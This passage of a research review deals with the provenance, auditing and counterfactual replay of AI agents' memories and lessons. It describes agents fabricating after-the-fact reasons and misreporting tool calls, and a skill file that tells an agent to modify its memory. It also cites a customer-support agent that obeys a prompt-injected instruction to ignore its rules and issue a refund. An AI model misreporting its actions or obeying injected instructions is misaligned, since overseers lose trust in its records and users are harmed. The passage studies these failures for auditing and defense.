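Records also need links between their entries. Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph of items and events, then derive a smaller graph that shows what supports or contradicts what. Different runs can produce the same smaller graph, so a system that keeps only the supporting evidence for each lesson can't reconstruct how the agent behaved. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets they catalogued tests the whole chain.

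Ding and colleagues list five properties that a persistent memory should keep as it changes. Two of them are that provenance survives each change and that anyone rolling back an item can trace its effects. Audit and rollback both depend on the links between an item, its sources and its effects. Without those links, an auditor could examine only the text of the lamp rule, and a rollback would miss the vase run. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

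Someone can occasionally fill a gap in the record afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that a reader can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 21.5 to 24.5% correctly. If that test used groups of the same size, random guessing would have scored 17 to 25%.

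### Should the record include the model's reasoning?

An agent can take the same action in two runs for different reasons. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that checks a database's listener, the process that accepts incoming connections. The agent may be working through the system layer by layer, or it may have recognised the letters "TNS" in the error message. A lesson writer given only the check cannot tell whether the episode illustrates a general routine or a response to one kind of error. The Agent Execution Record therefore requires the agent to write down, at each step, why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion affects its plan.

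Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude reasoning from the Flight Recorder because its form varies between providers and model versions, which makes it unstable as evidence. Reasoning can also expose private information or intellectual property, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons to leave it out when a neutral third party may examine the records, but they matter less to a developer who wants to improve an agent and is free to store its output.

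The more serious objection is that the stated reasons may be false. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may make up a coherent explanation after the fact, or write plausible filler because the format requires it. Their worked example includes an unsupported statement, apparently by accident. The agent looks up the network name of a database, gets three addresses back, and writes that all three are "responding". In its final verdict, it cites this step as proof that every machine is reachable, and so rules out a network fault. But a name lookup returns addresses without contacting the machines behind them. A reader can catch the mistake because the record also contains the tool's output. A lesson writer who saw only the agent's statement could easily conclude that a successful lookup rules out a network fault.

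Neither paper measures how often written reasons match what drove an action. Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate 50 randomly chosen steps and to check whether agents that announce a certain test then run it, but they report no results for either. The second check would expose some false statements, though an agent can run the test it announced and still have chosen it for a reason other than the one it gave.

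Asking for reasons may also change the behaviour that the record is meant to capture. Vispute and Kadam say that structured statements often improve a model's answers, although they give no data. If they are right, lessons from runs that required explanations may not carry over to an agent that works without them.

Where privacy and contracts allow, there is still a good case for keeping the agent's reasoning, labelled as its own statement. It can help in choosing which of several lessons to test. Showing that a stated reason mattered requires removing the supposed cause and running the episode again.

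### Self-report and independent capture

The same doubts apply to an agent's report of its actions, but that report can be checked. Vispute and Kadam propose three programs that log the run independently. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Another logs the commands the agent runs in the shell, the computer's text interface. The third logs files that appear, change or disappear in the working folders. The agent can read these logs but not alter them.

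After the run, another program compares the logs with the agent's account. It looks for calls that the agent left out, invented, or reported with a different tool or input. The results go into a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which the agent has no part in writing. This comparison would catch the search that went to Ashburn instead of Montreal. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published any scores, and they don't give a formula for combining the parts.

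Independent logs can also be incomplete. For example, a Python script can start another program without going through the shell, and the shell log would then show only the script. It can also be hard to match what the agent reported with what the machine did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) examines this problem. The system it describes stores evidence from the agent's software separately from evidence from the operating system. The first might record that the agent called a tool with a certain command, and the second that a process started and a file changed.

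ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one process observed in a short period fits the command. It labels even this link "inferred" and doesn't treat it as proof that the command caused anything. This caution is sensible because a wrong link could teach an agent that a harmless tool deletes files.

The rule fails, however, when the system misses the true process and sees a similar one. When Wong and Chen removed the real process from test cases and left one lookalike, the system could make the wrong link. The basic version of ExecWeave often misses brief events because it checks the machine at intervals. It detected a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every 500. An event's absence from such a log is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen.

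Monitoring the whole machine also slows it down. ExecWeave added 62% to the running time of the longest of three test workloads and 409% to the shortest. These workloads read and wrote many files and started many processes, so the slowdown may be smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

Recording calls at the point where they leave the agent adds far less overhead. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a set of policies and logs it before it runs. This delay is negligible because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Two of these researchers helped to build Aegis, and the group acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the paper's case. The Flight Recorder has a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event, measured mostly on synthetic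 workloads.

This kind of recorder misses any action that doesn't pass through it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they don't promise a complete log. A developer could reasonably record tool calls in every run and use the slower method of observing the machine only for debugging or serious incidents.

These results suggest dividing the work of writing the record. The program that runs the tools can record the agent's actions and what the tools returned, the memory system can record the lessons it supplied and their versions, and the scorer can record the outcome. The agent needs to write only its reasons and its own judgement of how the task went.

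### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

An accurate record is still open to later changes. Someone might edit it to hide a mistake, or a faulty clean-up program might delete part of it. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before:

eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits the fifth entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the sixth.

The Flight Recorder also combines every hundred entries or so into a single summary hash and can publish these hashes on a public blockchain, where the log's owner can't alter them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows how often the system detected the tampering.

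| Tampering | Chain only | With batch summaries | With published summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also can't expose a rewritten history if someone has recalculated all the hashes, because each version is internally consistent. Detecting such a rewrite requires a copy or summary that the log's holder doesn't control. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, based on measured computing work and assumed fees. For an internal store of lessons, a copy that the agent's operators can't overwrite may be enough.

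These protections cover an entry only from the moment the system writes it. If the logging program had entered the agent's verdict on the vase run as the official outcome, the chain would have preserved "success". The chain also cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder. After an attacker takes control of the machine, new entries may be false when they are written. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signature, so a system has to protect its entries as it writes them.

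Few agent systems protect their records in a way that would reveal tampering. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues survey do, and Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of such protection in the work they reviewed.

Lessons need the same protection as episodes. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, they found a skill with instructions for the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. A malicious skill could plant a lesson the same way. A protected log of episodes would not reveal the planted text unless the system also logged every change to the memory and the episode or skill it came from.

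## How can one check that a lesson follows from its episodes?

One way to check a lesson against its episodes is to give the lesson writer the same evidence again and see whether it reaches the same lesson. Another is to judge whether the evidence justifies the lesson, regardless of what wrote it. Both methods proved unreliable when researchers tried them in 2026. A model that processed the same documents twice produced largely different results, and language models approved most of the unsupported memories they had to judge.

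### Recording how the system wrote a lesson

Each lesson needs its own record of how it was written. The record should include the episodes in their order, the earlier lessons, the model, its exact prompt and anything else the model was given, such as scores, a judge's comments or the correct answer to the task.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each lesson with the identifier of its source run and a description of the outcome. When the system merges lessons, it stores the identifiers of all the source runs and the time of creation. Someone could use these fields to find the runs but not to repeat the step that turned them into a lesson, because the list of fields includes neither the model that wrote the lesson nor the prompt it was given. Wang and colleagues recommend also storing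 which agent wrote each item, what operation produced it, how it has changed since, and whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision.

A record for the edit that spoiled the lamp rule might look like this. All the details are illustrative.

```
Write           Lamp rule, version 2 to version 3
Result          Rule list, version 17 to version 18
Writer          Model M build 12, writer prompt 4, temperature 0.7
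Episodes read   pencil-014, book-007, mug-022, in that order, full logs
Also shown      Rule list, version 17; success labels from the simulator
Not shown       Failed runs; reference answers
Raw output      Stored in full
```

### A lesson written with the answer in view

The "also shown" line can explain a failure that the episodes alone would not. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that has an agent attempt each task eight times and then writes a lesson by comparing the attempts. They tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. One site was GitLab, where programmers store and share code in repositories, and users can star a repository to show that they like it.

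In one task, the agent had to find which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to. There were none, so the benchmark's reference answer was "N/A". In an early version of Hippo, the lesson writer could see this answer, and it wrote a lesson to return N/A if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered N/A, although the correct answers were repositories. It failed all three tasks in all eight attempts.

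The advice is sound if taken literally, but it gives the agent no way to check whether a repository passes the threshold. The lesson writer didn't need to find one because it already had the answer.

A later version produced a much better lesson, which told the agent to open its own projects, sort them by stars and check the numbers. The agent then solved the same three tasks in all eight attempts, along with a fourth. But Song and colleagues had both withheld the reference answer from the lesson writer and stopped treating lucky successes as good examples. They point out that the comparison can't show which change made the difference. Someone could find out by rerunning the lesson writer on the original attempts with one change at a time, provided the system had kept those attempts and the rest of the writer's input.

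WebArena's evaluator accepted 7,937 of the attempts that Song and colleagues recorded, and a language model classified 412 of these (about 5%) as flukes. In 345 of the 412, the agent gave no final answer. In one case, the agent took a single action, noted that it still had to check the user's activity, and stopped. The evaluator compared this empty answer with "N/A" and marked it correct. Two people reviewed 200 of the accepted attempts, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 94.3% of those where they had both reached the same clear verdict. A success label is therefore poor evidence for a lesson unless a person or a model has also read the log.

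Withholding the reference answer from the lesson writer does not fully keep it out of the lessons. In the current version of Hippo, the judge still sees the answer, and the lesson writer reads the judge's comments. On one shopping task, the agent had to total the user's spending on food-related items in a month. It failed all eight times, and the judge commented that its totals left out items and shipping costs. The lesson writer turned this into advice to add each item's share of the shipping. On a later home-decoration task, the agent answered $260.69 without the lesson and $265.69, the correct amount, with it. On another related task, the lesson didn't help because the evaluator rejected an equal split of the shipping cost.

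A reader could learn the price of shipping from the eight failed logs, but not that the benchmark counted it as spending on food. That information came from the reference answer, through the judge, so the logs alone don't contain the evidence for the most important part of the lesson.

*SkillRevise* (2026) describes a method for revising agents' skills after test runs. To prevent this kind of leak, a stored skill may not contain a remembered path or value and must instead tell the agent how to find or check it. The specific observation is kept in the skill's provenance. A manual audit of the stored skills found no leaked answers, though the paper notes that this does not prove every earlier draft was clean.

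Another precaution is to have different models write and approve the lessons. Ding and colleagues observe that systems often store a lesson on the agent's own judgement, without separately testing whether it is true. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) proposes a design in which two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and suggests lessons, and the system stores only those that both original models approve. By contrast, Hippo uses the same model to act, judge and write, and Song and colleagues warn that the model's blind spots may let false lessons persist. Separate reviewers might notice an inference that the first model missed. But if they all read the same misleading success label or leaked answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the lesson is true.

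### Checking every claim against the earlier history

A system can also require the lesson writer to cite its evidence. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may store "API X is unreliable" only if it can point to three specific failures. But citations can be incomplete or fail to support the lesson. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao measure how often each happens, using a method they call DerivAudit.

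DerivAudit breaks each memory into all the claims that must be true for the whole to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" contains the claims that the user moved, that there was a new job, and that the job caused the move. Liu and Zhao write O(m) for the set of claims in memory m, and E for the available evidence. The memory is valid, Y = 1, only if the evidence supports every claim:

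Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every claim in O(m), otherwise 0

By this test the lamp rule fails as a whole, because the pencil log contradicts its claim about the surface.

Liu and Zhao applied this test to 400 unedited memories that language models had written about long conversations. They checked each memory twice, once against only the passages the model had cited and once with up to 12 more passages found by keyword search. The search covered only the part of the conversation before the memory was written. They excluded earlier memories, which might have repeated the same mistake.

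Two instances of a language model labelled every claim independently, and a third settled their disagreements without being shown which instance had given which answer. The instances answered three questions about each claim: whether it was definite enough to test, whether some of the evidence established it, and whether some of the evidence refuted it. A fixed rule then converted the answers into a label, so that claims lacking evidence were kept separate from claims the evidence refuted. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96.0% of the labels.

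The cited passages were not enough to establish 42.5% of the memories from one set of conversations and 51.0% of those from the other. In both sets, passages that the writer had not cited supplied the missing support for about 60% of these memories. A reviewer who deleted every memory with inadequate citations would therefore have deleted more valid memories than invalid ones.

Even with the wider history, 17 to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. In one case, Tim said that he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had been playing the piano again for about four months. The memory recorded that he had been learning the violin for four months. In another case, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and had supportive friends. The memory recorded that she was already building the academy with her friends' support.

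The search might have missed relevant passages, so Liu and Zhao counted a case as unresolved when the search reached its limit. After they removed these and other unclear cases, 391 memories remained, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not.

### Why verifiers let false memories through

A deployed system would need to make this judgement automatically before storing a memory. Liu and Zhao tested three open models as verifiers, each with 30 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 78 unsupported memories each one admitted. In the last column, the verifier also received a list of the claims in the memory.

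| Verifier | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history and list of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The verifiers also admitted 84 to 97% of the supported memories, so they approved most memories, whether supported or not. Without a verifier, 20% of the stored memories would have been unsupported. At these rates, the best combination in the table would have reduced that share to about 14%, and the worst to about 19%. The figures depend partly on how strict the verifier is. Liu and Zhao tuned a threshold for Qwen but used the other two models' yes-or-no answers unadjusted, so the table is weak evidence of which model is best. A stronger model might also do better than any of them.

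The wider history helped the verifiers recognise valid memories with incomplete citations. Gemma admitted 58.0% of these when it saw only the citations and 95.5% when it saw more of the history. But two of the three models also admitted more false memories when they had more evidence. Liu and Zhao call a related pattern the "distributed-evidence paradox". A valid memory often combines facts from several places, but several plausible facts can make a false combination harder to reject.

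One study used 70 groups of constructed examples, each including an invalid memory that connected facts stated in different parts of a conversation, although nothing in the conversation supported the connection. Qwen rejected only 8.6% of these memories when it judged each one as a whole. Adding a list of the claims raised the rate to only 11.4%.

In a further test, Liu and Zhao kept the invalid memory but replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages of similar length. Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 88.4% to 10.1%, so the length of the evidence was not the main problem. The model seems to accept a statement when each part of it appears in the evidence, even if nothing connects the parts. In the violin example, the conversation mentions both the instrument and the four months, but the memory wrongly joins them. Warning the model was not enough, because its prompt already required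 the evidence to support the connection itself.

Checking the facts in a memory one by one makes unsupported connections between them harder to catch. "The user moved to Boston" and "the user has a new job" can both pass without any check that one happened because of the other. In a test with 512 constructed records, Qwen caught 60.8% of the unsupported connections when it judged the memory as a whole, but 16.5% when it checked the facts separately. The other two models caught none when checking separately. A breakdown into claims must therefore include the connections between facts.

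A strict check can also reject good memories just because there are more claims to confirm. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and asked the verifiers to confirm four additional true claims. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

A memory that passes a check may still change when it is later rewritten. Among the memories Qwen wrote, the share that misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real rose from 12.0% at first to 92.6% after four rounds of rewriting. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, it would be sensible to compare each new version with the original history, not just the previous version.

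DerivAudit fits lessons that report particular facts better than lessons that state general rules. Its test data were conversations about people's lives, where a memory usually reports a particular fact. A rule such as "open closed cabinets one after another" also applies to cabinets that no episode contains, so no set of episodes strictly proves it. For a rule like this, a reviewer can instead check whether the cited episodes are real instances of it, whether other episodes contradict it, and whether its wording goes further than the evidence suggests.

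### Support sets

A plain list of sources doesn't show whether a lesson needs all of them or whether any one would do. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) addresses this with PolyGraph, a system that requires a model to record alternative groups of evidence for everything it writes. The model records each group, called a support set, as sufficient without the others.

Suppose an agent has learned that it must hold the object while the lamp is on. In episode 1, the lamp was on and the object lay on the desk, and the task did not end. In episode 2, the agent held the object with the lamp off, and the task did not end either. Together, these two episodes show that both conditions are necessary. In episode 3, the agent tried each condition separately without success, then combined them and finished the task, so this episode is enough by itself. The lesson, a, has two support sets:

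L(a) = {{1, 2}, {3}}

If someone withdraws a set of episodes D, the lesson survives when at least one support set has nothing in common with D:

a survives if Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one Sᵢ in L(a)

Suppose a lesson follows from either of two sets of episodes, {1, 2} or {3}. If someone withdraws episode 1, the lesson still follows from episode 3. If they withdraw episode 3 instead, it still follows from episodes 1 and 2. If they withdraw both, the lesson no longer follows, because episode 2 is not enough by itself.

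This calculation requires no language model, and it took 1 to 21 milliseconds on a collection of 24,381 items. Storing support sets instead of plain source lists made the collection about 10% larger. Choudhary estimates that writing the support sets would have cost about $0.30 at list prices.

Support sets record only the evidence for a lesson. A new episode can't remove an item's existing support, so under PolyGraph's rule new evidence never makes an item less secure. If the pencil run had happened after the lamp rule was adopted, the rule's support sets would have stayed intact even though the new log refuted it. This is a serious gap for an agent's lessons, so a system would need to record contradictions separately.

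### Asking the lesson writer again

A support set is only the model's own statement about its evidence. Choudhary tested these statements by re-derivation, which means removing the withdrawn evidence, showing the model what was left, and asking whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion. Because the model's answers vary, he asked five times. He counted the conclusion as surviving if the model said yes at least four times, and as fallen if it said yes at most once. He treated two or three yeses as undecided and did not score those cases. Five attempts give only a rough answer, because a model that would say yes 60% of the time would still say yes at least four times in about a third of such tests.

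The items came from a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. Claude Sonnet had built it from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. Some items were narrow, such as a decision that two names referred to the same thing. Others were summaries of several sentences, which are closer to the lessons an agent writes.

Rebuilding the whole graph without the retracted papers and looking for differences would not reliably show what those papers contributed, because rebuilding itself changes the graph. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. Most of the differences were relations that followed automatically from other entries, so one changed entry could produce many more differences.

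Leaving out 61 papers changed less than rebuilding with no changes. The third build probably reused the model's stored answers for the remaining papers, since the system kept such answers and most of the original summaries survived in that build. This suggests that a system should keep the lesson writer's raw outputs, so that someone can repeat the steps a deletion affects without randomly changing everything else.

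Stored outputs need checking too. At one point, the software that ran the model returned a usage-limit message, which the system saved as the answer to 1,123 prompts. Two builds then extracted nothing from their documents, and a check for empty graphs revealed the fault. Without that check, someone might have concluded that the abstracts supported no findings.

Quite different sets of stored memories could also lead to similar benchmark scores. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system with the model's randomness set to zero, in which the number of correct answers varied by only 13 out of 1,540. This comparison covers only answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether the system stored the same memories each time.

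Choudhary tested the support sets against two kinds of withdrawal, one of the retracted papers and the other of every statement that used a type of relation judged unsound. For decisions that two names meant the same thing, the support sets agreed with re-derivation in 68.4% and 84.6% of cases. The results for summaries depended on how the model recorded its support. The table shows agreement with re-derivation and the number of items with a clear result.

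| Support recorded for summaries | Retracted papers removed | Type of relation removed |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed list per summary | 33.3% of 6 | 36.4% of 22 |
| Sets that each support the whole summary | 100% of 7 | 90.5% of 21 |
| Sets for each sentence | 100% of 61 sentences | 87.6% of 121 sentences |

The mixed list failed because of how the system stored it. The prompt was written to get the facts each sentence relied on, but the system treated every answer as enough to support the whole summary. The system could therefore keep a summary when only one of its sentences still had support. All the errors for these lists were of this kind.

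When the model had to find evidence for the whole summary at once, it rarely named any alternatives. Its answers were accurate, but almost any withdrawal removed the entire summary. Finding evidence for each sentence separately let the system remove some sentences and keep the rest.

These samples are small. The mixed lists yielded only 28 clear results across the two withdrawals, and the sentences in the last row are not independent, because they came from fewer than 40 summaries. Choudhary also tested ten random withdrawals. In 41.3% of the 109 clear results for summaries with mixed lists, the list wrongly kept the summary. That rate is lower than in the original test but still more than twice the 18.1% for decisions about names. In a collection of US Supreme Court opinions, the mixed lists also did worse than the decisions about names. But all the models came from one company, and the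 collections held at most 300 documents.

The improvement also came with shorter sentences. When the model had to support each sentence, it wrote 857 sentences averaging 7 words, whereas before it had written 181 averaging 16 words. Most of the new sentences relied on a single statement from a single paper. Short claims are easier to support, but an agent's lesson is useful because it brings several episodes together. An agent given a list of small, perfectly supported facts might have to generalise from them again on every task.

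### Reproducible lessons and justified lessons

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) quotes the US National Academies' definition of reproducing a result, "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods". Deriving a lesson again from its episodes tests something close to this, but it doesn't show whether the evidence justifies the lesson.

A model can reproduce a lesson without evidence if it learned the answer in training. If someone removes the only paper behind a statement, the model may still write the statement, and Choudhary's audit then counts it as surviving although none of the remaining sources support it. He tried to reduce this problem by hiding the earlier conclusion and asking an open question, such as whether two names refer to the same thing. The models then accepted even more of the decisions about names, apparently because they relied on how the names looked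 and what they had learned in training.

A well-supported lesson can also fail to reappear when the same episodes are processed again. The two graphs built from the same abstracts shared no summaries, but the summaries in both could still be true. The model may have worded the same finding differently or summarized a different finding.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction for models' answers. A corroborative source supports what an answer states, whichever model wrote the answer. A contributive source is training data that led a particular model to give that answer. The episodes that justify an agent's lesson may likewise differ from the material that led the model to write it. In the shopping example, the judge's comments led to the advice about shipping, but the logs alone did not justify it.

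The right test depends on the purpose. Finding out what the memory would have contained without a bad episode requires re-derivation with the original model and prompt. Deciding whether an agent should follow a lesson requires judging whether the episodes justify it, which a different model or a person can do. Removing all information that came from a deleted source also requires this kind of judgement, because the model's ability to write the information again is part of the problem. Choudhary suggests having people check the affected items against the remaining sources, but had not yet done so.

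A justified memory can still be false, because its source can be wrong or out of date. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with the memory of groups of agents, gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that stays in the record after someone cancels the booking. A memory that the room is booked would still match its source. A lesson can also follow from its episodes and still make the agent do worse, as the advice to return N/A did. Checking for this requires running the agent with and without the lesson.

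## How can a lesson be tested against what would have happened otherwise?

Testing whether a lesson helps means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. One way is to rerun a recorded episode with a single change, such as removing the lesson from the prompt. This works only if the record can restore the episode faithfully, and researchers rarely measure whether it can. The other way is to use existing logs and correct for the circumstances in which the agent chose each action. This requires knowing how likely each choice was, and logs of language agents often don't contain those probabilities.

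### One label for many actions

Most episodes end with a single label for everything the agent did. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the decision from the step before, though it is the obvious step to blame. A lesson writer who blamed it might write a rule about the refund tool, when the agent's mistake was to obey an instruction in a customer's message.

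A language model can't reliably find the decisive step by reading the log. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, Shah puts the best accuracy at about 14%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a skilled reader can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it using only a finished transcript. They cite a method called AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. AgentLocate never makes the correction, but has a model read the log and estimate what would have followed.

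The claim that the lamp rule caused the vase failure is also weak because it rests mainly on a model's interpretation of the logs. The agent succeeded in all three runs without memory, but that is compatible with a true success rate as low as 44% (the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion), so the failed run could have been bad luck. More runs from the same starting position, with and without the rule, would test whether the rule caused the failure.

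### How record and replay works

Programmers have long used record and replay to debug ordinary software. Most of a program does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so only the inputs that can vary need recording. For an agent, these include the model's replies, the tools' results, the time and any random numbers. The method has four steps:

1. During the original run, a recorder stores every input that could differ next time.
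2. For the replay, a developer starts the agent's program again from the same starting state.
3. Whenever the program requests one of those inputs, the recorder supplies the stored copy.
4. The rest of the program runs normally.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents. Developers mark the points where the program calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Chronicle stores the input and output each time the program passes one of these points. During a replay, the third call to the model receives the third stored reply. If the program makes more or fewer calls than in the original run, the replay stops with an error. Chronicle doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same. Any call the developer forgot to mark runs live.

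Recording took 23 microseconds per call and caused no detectable delay in a test with a real model, whose replies took about three seconds. Chawla and Koul replayed their recorded runs 20 times with no differences and no model calls. Those runs used simple stand-ins for the model, so the result shows that the replay mechanism works, but not that it can handle a real provider.

A full replay takes every reply from the record, so it can reveal a bug in the code between the calls but not what the agent would have done without a lesson. Finding that out requires running the model again.

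### Why a model varies at temperature zero

Hosted models can give different replies to identical requests even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score. Shah explains that this variation comes from how computers add numbers. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A provider's server processes many requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

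Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also got exact replays on a server they controlled, where all 34 calls matched bit for bit. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, at a temperature of 1.0, none of four pairs of replies matched. The hosted sample is very small, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

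Once one model reply differs from the record, the agent's next request usually differs too, and the record has nothing to compare it with. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the original run. The record should therefore store the model's replies so that a replay can use them as inputs. Where the model must run live, evaluators should compare several runs with the change to several without it.

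### What counts as the same run?

Two runs can reach the same final verdict and differ in almost everything else. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this on 71 failed AppWorld runs from an old archive. They reran the agent's recorded code, without a model, in two ways. One used the declared settings, including a fixed random seed. The other also reset the random-number generator before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original in both of two attempts.

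| What had to match | Declared settings | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

With the declared settings, 25 runs failed the strictest test because they printed different expiry times for login tokens. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run, 24 of these reached the right database state and verdict, and the other timed out. Another four runs printed the right text and got the right verdict but left different data, including password-reset codes.

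The looser test is not always better. Differences in printed expiry times had little effect here because the code was fixed, but a live agent reads those times and may act on them. The verdict is also easy to reproduce when every run in the sample failed, since an agent can fail the same task in many ways.

The timing of the snapshot also matters. AppWorld's grader changed which database the export program read from. Liu and Lu exported the data before grading. If they had exported it afterward, the strict test would have admitted 35 and 58 runs instead of 42 and 68.

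*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which analysed 2,957 runs on synthetic cases, shows the same problem in live reruns of agents doing financial work. Across three runs of each case in a task about repairing faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time on 84% of cases, but used the same set of tools on 56% and the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The reverse happened on a compliance task, where GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, changed its decision in three cases while its sequence of tools stayed the same.

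In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that passes a case to a person. A lesson about when to involve a person could draw on the first run but not the other two. The agent may not have chosen "quarantine" in all three runs, because the software recorded that label whenever it couldn't read the agent's decision, and the logs don't show when it did so.

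The number of runs also affects these percentages. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs would all agree 73% of the time, but eight would all agree only about 43% of the time. The study ran local models eight times and hosted models three times, so its figures don't show which kind is more consistent. One model scored 100% for repeating its tool use because it never used any tools.

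The test should depend on the lesson. For the lamp rule, the state of the room has to match at each turn, while the wording of the agent's reasoning matters less. For a lesson about where to search first, the order of the commands has to match, and for one about which customer to contact, their arguments have to match too.

### Hidden state

A replay can pass every check and still be in a different state from the original. In one AppWorld episode studied by Liu and Lu, two reconstructions matched the record in text, database and verdict. Liu and Lu then ran one extra command in both reconstructions to request a password-reset code. The replies were identical, but the stored codes differed because the two random-number generators had reached different points in their sequences. Setting both generators to the same point removed the difference.

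Either reset code would have worked, so that difference was harmless. The difference in login tokens was more serious. One reconstruction issued a new token at each login, while the other issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu logged out of the latest session and tried to use the first token again. The first reconstruction accepted it and added a record to a playlist, but the second refused it because the logout had cancelled the shared token.

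Snapshots have the same problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a scripted agent in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, and took snapshots at 24 points. Each restored snapshot had the same hash as the original, but its continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator. A snapshot of a working folder, such as AgentRewind's, would normally leave it out too.

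Comparing restored copies with each other didn't reveal the fault, because all five copies from each point resumed at the same wrong position and so always agreed. The final verdict didn't reveal it either, because the scripted agent kept retrying until it succeeded. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp stored and restored the generator's position, all 24 continuations matched the original.

One check is to restore the episode unchanged, let it continue, and measure how often it agrees with the original run. This measurement is called a replay certificate. If an unchanged replay already departs from the original, a single changed replay can't show the effect of removing a lesson.

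### Changing one step

In a counterfactual replay, someone changes one thing and keeps the rest as recorded. Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, represents a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where s₀ is what the agent sees at the start, each a is an action, each o is the result that comes back, and y is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1. A developer can make the agent choose an action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history in the prompt, or switch to another model. The agent then continues from that point several times, and the system reports how the share of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.

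The natural way to test a lesson is to edit the history and run the agent again. For the vase run, one set of reruns could start with the lamp rule deleted from the prompt, and a second set could start with a corrected rule that tells the agent to hold the object. Comparing the two sets would show whether the false wording caused the failure or whether any advice about the lamp would have caused it.

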